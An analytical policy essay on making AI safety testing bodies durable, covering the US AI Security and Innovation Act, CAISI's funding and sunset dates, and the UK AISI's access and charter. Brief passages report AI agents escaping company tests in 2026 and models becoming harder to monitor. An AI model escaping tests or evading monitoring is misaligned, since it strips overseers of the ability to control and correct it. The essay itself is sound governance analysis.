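| Models the centre focuses on | "Covered frontier systems", which NIST defines | "Covered artificial intelligence systems", which NIST defines in coordination with intelligence, cybersecurity and science officials |
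| Partners for voluntary testing | Any organisation able to develop or evaluate such systems | The same, except those located in a foreign adversary |
| American leadership in AI | The centre must "ensure" it | The centre must "support activities to ensure" it |
| Limits on regulation | No new regulatory power for the director or any other agency | No regulatory power for the director |

The change on American leadership makes the bill more realistic, since no testing centre can ensure that a country leads the world in AI. Dropping the duty to publish is more serious, because outsiders can check published guidance more easily than any other part of the centre's work.

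The new definition also matters because it sets the scope of many of the centre's duties. The head of NIST, acting through the centre's director, would have 180 days to publish it, in coordination with the director of national intelligence, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If the definition covered only models able to carry out major cyberattacks, a model that could help someone make a pathogen might fall outside the testing agreements the bill requires the centre to offer. The director could still evaluate any other "relevant" system, but would not have to.

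Members then added three tasks by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee's record. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added standards for AI agents. Foushee added research on explaining how models work. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added the assessment of trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. His amendment would give CAISI a legal reason to study this development. AISI's directors warned Andy Burnham about it five months later.

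The main clauses on the centre's existence, director, funding and end date stayed the same.

### The clauses and the five parts of durability

The table shows which part of durability each clause would affect. A dash means that the clause has little or no direct effect.

| Clause | Existence | Task | Money and staff | Powers | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary "shall establish" the centre in NIST | Protects | – | – | – | Fixes the host agency |
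| Secretary appoints a director within three months | Helps slightly | – | – | – | Keeps the director under the Secretary |
| Listed duties | Helps | Protects in broad terms | – | – | – |
| Confidentiality for companies | – | Encourages voluntary access | – | – | – |
| Optional publication of evaluations | – | Leaves publication unprotected | – | – | – |
| Part in White House talks on AI policy | – | – | – | – | Strengthens |
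| Up to 15 specially paid experts | – | – | Helps with hiring | – | – |
| $20 million a year authorised | – | – | Sets a target but provides nothing | – | – |
| No regulatory power | – | – | – | Rules them out | – |
| End after five years | Ends the protection | Ends the protection | Ends the hiring power | – | Ends the protection |

**Existence.** The 60-day deadline is specific enough for a court to enforce, if someone has standing to sue. The bill does not use the word "maintain", but a court would probably read the duty as continuing, because the centre could not carry out its duties if the Secretary closed it.

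The bill does not mention CAISI, the existing centre. The simplest way for the Secretary to comply would be to rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. But the bill has no clause to carry over CAISI's staff, contracts or testing agreements. Congress included such a clause when it turned the National Bureau of Standards into NIST. A Secretary who wanted a fresh start could create a new centre and let CAISI's agreements lapse.

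Chris Fall left as CAISI's director in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while leading the search for a successor (Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). The bill's clause on the director would help by requiring an appointment within three months of enactment. But it has no deadline for filling a later vacancy, no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. If the new director also left after three months, the Secretary could argue that the duty to appoint one had already been met.

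**Task.** A few duties are specific, the kind a court can order an agency to carry out. The centre must create a process through which companies can agree to classified or unclassified testing, and NIST must publish its definition on time. Most of the other duties are broader. The centre must evaluate systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, but the bill sets no minimum number, so a reluctant director could test one American and one Chinese model a year and claim to have complied.

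The bill also would not require the centre to resume publishing its research, which the Associated Press found it had stopped doing. The director "may" publish evaluations, but would need a developer's consent to release information the developer had shared. The centre would need no consent to publish its tests of a Chinese model that anyone can download, so the public might learn much more about the flaws of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

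Congress would receive an annual report on the centre's budget, goals, staffing gaps and findings about new AI capabilities. This would make it harder to weaken the centre unnoticed. But the Commerce Secretary would submit the report, so the director would have no guaranteed way to tell Congress about a disagreement with the Secretary.

**Place in government.** The Secretary could study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency, but could not do either without a new law. The director would gain the right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the president's science office.

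This requirement would strengthen CAISI's position after an executive order that gave the NSA the main role in deciding which models qualify for early government access. It would also give a legal basis to the kind of direct contact with the White House that worried CAISI's critics in November. The bill protects the director's right to speak to the White House more clearly than it protects the centre's findings from White House pressure. A president could also avoid the requirement by making decisions in informal conversations.

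**Powers.** The bill would give the centre no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", and developers could refuse to cooperate with it. It would also bar government at any level from using information a company shared with the centre to regulate the activity that information concerns.

This protection might have reassured Anthropic in June. Tech Policy Press reported that Fall took part in talks with the company about restoring access to its models. A developer in that position may wonder whether information it gave testers will reach the officials restricting its product. The bill does not specify whether an export-control letter counts as regulation, but a court could reasonably decide it does.

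**Funding.** The bill authorises $20 million, which is twice CAISI's limit for fiscal 2026 but less than the $27 million or $28 million the Trump administration requested for 2027. Appropriators who wanted to spend less than the president requested could therefore cite the bill.

NIST's special hiring power covers only 15 technical experts across the whole agency. The bill would give the centre 15 such posts of its own, with salaries up to the vice president's. The limit applies only to these posts, so the Secretary could hire as many other staff as the budget allowed.

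### How the end date fits the funding

The bill authorises funding for six fiscal years, and its new section would end five years after the bill is signed. These periods are consistent because the US fiscal year begins on 1 October, so five years starting in December overlap with six fiscal years. If Trump signed the bill on 15 December 2026, the section would end on 15 December 2031.

| Fiscal year | Part of the year the section is in force | Months | Authorised funding |
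|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15 December 2026 to 30 September 2027 | 9.5 | $20 million |
| 2028 to 2031 | All four years | 48 | $80 million |
| 2032 | 1 October to 15 December 2031 | 2.5 | $20 million |
| Total | Five years | 60 | $120 million |

Congress would therefore authorise $20 million for a fiscal year in which the section applied for only two and a half months. If the centre spent evenly over the year, it would use about $4.2 million before the section ended. Appropriators could provide the full amount if they expected Congress to renew the section, or much less if they did not.

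If the larger draft became law on the same day, its authorised funding would instead stop first, on 30 September 2029, and its section on the centre would end on 15 December. The gap would matter less than it seems, because any money Congress had provided would stay available until the centre spent it.

Neither end date would force CAISI to close. NIST could keep it open under its general functions, as it does now. But the Secretary would no longer have a duty to run a centre, and the special hiring power would lapse.

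The protection for companies' information would also become uncertain. Suppose a developer gave the centre details of a dangerous flaw in 2030. After December 2031, a journalist could request the records and argue that the exemption from disclosure had ended. The developer could rely on other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, but developers might not want to take that risk and could share less as the end date approached. A sentence preserving the protection for information already shared would solve the problem.

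The difference between three years and five also matters politically. The next president takes office in January 2029, and American agencies have historically been more likely to be closed under a president from a different party. A three-year law signed in December 2026 would expire in the new president's first year, when the administration would be deciding which of its predecessor's programmes to keep, while a five-year law would last nearly three years into that presidency.

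### Why the sponsors support it

According to MeriTalk, Obernolte's plan to make CAISI's work permanent builds on recommendations from a bipartisan House AI task force he co-led in the previous Congress. The five-year limit fits poorly with that aim, because the legal protection would lapse unless a future Congress renewed it.

The other supporters emphasised different benefits. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of House Science and a sponsor of the bill, linked it to the administration's plans for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks (Babin, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). Foushee wanted the government to get better at testing the most advanced systems (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures*, 2026). Lofgren called the bill "critical legislation" for measuring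 the risks of advanced AI.

The broad list of duties makes this alliance possible. A Republican can support a centre that assesses Chinese models and strengthens cybersecurity, and a Democrat can support one that studies how models might escape human control. The same breadth would let a later Secretary neglect either half of the work.

Many of the bill's supporters thought $20 million was too little. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient", but he withdrew his $100 million amendment along with a proposal to remove the limit of 15 experts. Roll Call reported that he expected to have a better idea of the right budget when the bill was ready for a full House vote.

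Babin supported a higher figure and suggested that even the proposed increases might be too small, but he wanted to authorise the centre in a way that would "not undermine future progress on the bill". The sponsors seem to have prioritised an early, unanimous vote over a realistic budget. That was sensible if they can raise the figure later, because an authorisation doesn't itself provide money. But the low figure could remain in the final law, and appropriators could then use it to judge the centre's needs.

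Two more amendments never reached a vote. Foushee withdrew a proposal for the centre to assess AI's risks to children. Lofgren withdrew one on funding and the repayment of loans, which probably concerned the money CAISI had received from the Technology Modernization Fund.

### Objections to the larger draft

The Great American AI Act met much more opposition, mainly over its three-year pause on state laws. The pause would apply to laws on the development of AI models, according to Axios. Civil society organisations, AI safety advocates and labour groups objected, and one group called it "a generational mistake" to stop states from dealing with new harms, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Democrats in Congress also criticised the pause, while some Republicans thought the draft's rules for developers could hold back innovation.

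The case for combining the two is that developers would accept audits and incident reporting in return for one set of national rules instead of many state ones. Without the pause, companies would have less reason to support a stronger CAISI.

The weakness of this bargain is that the pause would take effect by law, while the $100 million a year would depend on later budget decisions. If Congress provided only $10 million, states would lose the power to enforce their own rules while the federal centre lacked the staff to read audit reports and license auditors. The draft's fees could cover some of the shortfall, but the centre would first have to write a rule setting them. One solution would be to start the pause only once the centre had enough money and staff to do its work.

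The committee's unanimous vote for the AI Security and Innovation Act suggests that the centre itself is not the main source of disagreement. By separating CAISI from the dispute over state laws, the sponsors made putting the centre into law much easier to support. They also dropped the draft's compulsory reporting and audits, which would have given CAISI information it now gets only when developers choose to share it.

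### Where the bills stood in December 2026

| Text | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee on 26 February |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Sent to House Science and several other committees on 27 April |
| Great American AI Act | Published as a discussion draft in June |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by House Science on 25 June |
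| Annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Passed by the House and approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October |

The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee vote as the latest action on that bill. The American Leadership in AI Act faces a longer route because it went to committees including Energy and Commerce and Agriculture as well as Science (U.S. House of Representatives, *H. R. 8516*, 2026), so more chairmen can delay it or demand changes.

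All these texts will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The defence bill is one possible route, because Congress passes one every year and members often attach unrelated measures to it. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which the AI Security and Innovation Act would amend, became law as part of a defence bill after Congress overrode Trump's veto.

By October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the new defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. CAISI's supporters could ask the negotiators to include their bill, but any disagreement about its budget or about state laws would give the negotiators a reason to leave it out.

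In September Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was also discussing a bipartisan AI safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Cruz chairs the committee that received the Future of AI Innovation Act, and Thune, as majority leader, largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor. A bill from the three senators could include a clause on CAISI, or it could take time and attention that Young and Cantwell's bill needs.

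Cantwell, one of the main sponsors of the Senate bill, has since released a separate framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. This suggests that she no longer considers voluntary standards enough.

Democrats take the majority in January 2027, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). CAISI's supporters in both parties could reintroduce their bills within days. But the bills would need new committee votes, and Democrats who want binding rules for developers might be less willing to accept a bill that only secures a voluntary centre.

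## The case for waiting, and safeguards short of a full statute

Some people who want strong AI safety bodies also warn against legislating for them too quickly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, supported giving AISI a statutory basis but urged ministers to get the details right before legislating.

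### Definitions that go out of date

A legal definition can stay in force after the technology it was written for has changed. In 1986 the US Congress let investigators obtain emails stored for more than 180 days without a search warrant. Storage was expensive then, and legislators assumed that people had abandoned messages left on a server that long. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

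Definitions of advanced AI could become outdated much faster. The Tony Blair Institute's paper therefore advised leaving matters such as computing thresholds, access to models and evaluation methods to regulators and expert bodies. The EU's AI Act does this in part, by letting the Commission change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk.

The Act's exemption for research and testing is harder to change because it is in the main text, which only the European Parliament and the Council can rewrite. Constantin reported that lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the AI agents' escapes from company tests in the summer of 2026.

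This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of an act, but a much weaker reason to leave a testing institute without a basis in statute, because a clause requiring ministers to maintain the institute needs few technical definitions.

### A weak mandate that lasts

Legislators may also have to accept weak terms that then stay in force for years. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments, including a promise to set limits on the risks they would tolerate. In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute warned the government not to restrict itself by copying such commitments into an act. Companies could then treat their voluntary commitments as the most that the law should require.

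The American bills show how bargaining can narrow a mandate. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups joined the opposition to the draft Great American AI Act. The bill that later passed committee gives the centre no regulatory power. If that bill became law, anyone who wanted to add powers would have to renegotiate that compromise.

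But legislators can also strengthen a first law later. The EU expanded its AI Office's powers two years after passing the AI Act, whereas Canada waited a long time and got no regulator.

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for "optionality", or keeping choices open, because nobody knows what the most powerful future systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. This counts against detailed rules now, but LawAI also assumes that such systems will eventually need some government oversight. A government that has lost its expert testers by then will have fewer choices, so the same reasoning supports protecting the testers early.

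### Do companies share less with a body that has powers?

The Tony Blair Institute argues that AISI would lose its position as a trusted technical body if it became a regulator. If so, developers would probably share more with AISI and CAISI, which have no powers, than with the EU AI Office.

Until the summer of 2026, the record partly fitted this prediction. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described working voluntarily with AISI and CAISI to test and strengthen their safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. In April 2026, AISI tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. It was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The AI Office was also in contact with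 Anthropic, but The Decoder could not establish in *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* whether the office had access to the model.

OpenAI was more open with the EU than Anthropic. That spring it gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Both companies knew the AI Office's enforcement powers would start in August, but this did not stop OpenAI from sharing its model.

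The US government also affected who got access. Anthropic invited ENISA to use Mythos, but the agency was still waiting for access on 1 July, after the American export restrictions, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It already had OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But ENISA cannot fine model makers under the AI Act, so its experience reveals little about how companies treat a body with that power.

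AISI's own access then failed on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

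The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. They appear to count from 24 September, when the press first reported the request, so the interruption was probably longer.

Meanwhile, the AI Office was using its new powers to demand information. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies replied, but written replies don't give the office access to the models. In an open letter described in the newsletter, campaigners and researchers warned that the Act's most demanding duties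 rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

So far, AISI has had earlier and closer access to some models, while the AI Office has been better able to insist on answers. The evidence is too thin to show that legal powers caused the difference. It comes mainly from two companies over 14 months, and the AI Office could enforce the rules for only four of those months. The public hears only about the access that companies or governments choose to disclose. AISI also has far more technical staff than the AI Office's safety unit, so developers may have learned more from its tests. AISI's lack of powers did not protect it when the White House intervened.

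### Keeping research apart from regulation

The Tony Blair Institute's paper takes Britain's National Data Guardian as a template. The Guardian issues guidance on the use of health data, while a separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, enforces data protection law. An AISI set up this way could speak frankly with developers about a weakness in an AI model without having to decide whether to punish them.

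The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, argues that the present separation of testing from regulation leaves AISI, despite its excellent technical skills, with little connection to anyone who can act on its findings, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. In the United States, ControlAI proposes combining testing and regulation in an independent agency outside the Commerce Department.

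This disagreement is about a body's powers. A legislature can give a research institute a statutory basis without making it a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommended this for AISI.

### Room to change direction

A later government may have good reasons to give a body new work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access to models now that this access is uncertain. They suggest it help British AI-testing companies become trusted suppliers, partly by developing Inspect, its free testing software. Several other national institutes already use Inspect. This work would go beyond AISI's present role in security research and need "a conscious political decision".

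Ministers can make that decision now without a new law. If an act were written narrowly, they might have to wait years for Parliament to find time to amend it. Parliament could avoid this by listing broad functions in the act and letting ministers add others with its approval.

Flexibility also makes bad changes easier. When AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear AI systems before they were ready. An act can require ministers to explain a change and win a vote on it, though it can't reliably separate wise changes from harmful ones.

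### Intermediate safeguards

Governments can also make a body more durable without passing a full statute. Some of the safeguards below need a short act or a clause in another law, while others need only a decision or an agreement.

| Device | What it mainly protects | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause with a mandatory review | Existence, until the end date | The legislature, by failing to renew |
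| Definitions left to the agency | Task, as technology changes | The agency |
| Legal duty to report to the legislature | Task, by exposing neglect | The legislature |
| Published charter | Task | A minister |
| Multi-year budget | Money | The finance ministry or the legislature |
| Arm's-length status | Place in government | A minister, or the legislature if an act grants the status |
| Agreement with a foreign institute | Task, through shared tests and knowledge | Either government |

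Texas combines sunset clauses with regular reviews. A commission examines most state agencies, usually every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a law to continue it. This makes legislators consider whether each agency should still exist. But in 2017 they ended their regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, because the renewal was being used as leverage in a dispute over other bills. The governor called a special session to save the board. CAISI could face the same danger under a law with a five-year limit.

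The EU shows the strengths and limits of leaving definitions to an agency. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the Commission says that the "serious incidents" developers must report include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. As LawAI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the guidelines carry weight because only the Commission enforces these rules, but they are not binding. A developer could decline to report a breach and argue in court that the Act's wording is narrower.

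A reporting duty gives a body an audience that ministers do not control. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires Britain's independent Climate Change Committee to report to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions, and the government must respond. Ministers may respond by rejecting the advice, so the duty can fail. A similar duty would still help AISI, whose November 2026 warning became public only because Andy Burnham chose to release it.

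AISI's founding paper serves as a published charter. The UK government used it to commit to "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems", which gives critics a standard to hold ministers to. But Peter Kyle was able to narrow the institute's task in 2025 with a single announcement.

The government also offered AISI long-term funding, which the Tony Blair Institute's paper put at £400 million until the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to build up existing regulators' AI skills. Such promises can fail when the government changes. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, saying its predecessor had not set aside the money. It revived one of them, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, the following year.

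A plan to give a body arm's-length status does little good unless the government carries it out. The National Data Guardian began in 2014 without a statute, and a 2018 act secured the post and its independence from the health department. Ministers also planned to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised on the use of data and AI, an independent body, but they never did. The Tony Blair Institute's paper says the failure to do so made the centre less effective.

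Agreements between institutes let them share methods and test models together, so some knowledge can survive if one of them closes. The UK and US signed one in April 2024, but it did not stop the White House from asking developers in September 2026 to keep their new models from AISI.

### Protection from an elected government

Voters can elect a government that wants to close an AI safety body or change its work. It is not obvious why an earlier government should be able to make that harder.

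Thomas Jefferson made the general objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the dead should not bind the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. He wrote that the power to repeal old laws does not give a new generation the same freedom, because factions and other obstacles can stop a majority from getting its way. Madison answered that constant expiry would create uncertainty and encourage fights over laws that most people were content to keep.

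Supporters of a statute can reply that legislation is also a democratic choice, and often a more open one than an executive decision. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) made a similar point when it complained that the US institute had no legislative authority and too little accountability. A statute would supply the authority and could provide accountability through reporting duties and regular reviews. Elected legislators would debate the body's task in public, and their successors could still change it.

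Jefferson's point that laws are hard to repeal is stronger in the United States, where a minority in the Senate can block a bill, than in Britain. Giving a law an end date reduces the problem in either country, but it creates the uncertainty that Madison feared.

The objection also depends on what the law protects. Giving testers a right to publish their findings helps voters judge how ministers and companies are handling the risks, whereas letting unelected officials decide how much risk the public should accept takes some control over a political choice away from voters. An act could follow the division of labour that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee favours, by protecting AISI's right to test and publish while leaving ministers to decide, and defend, what to do about the results.
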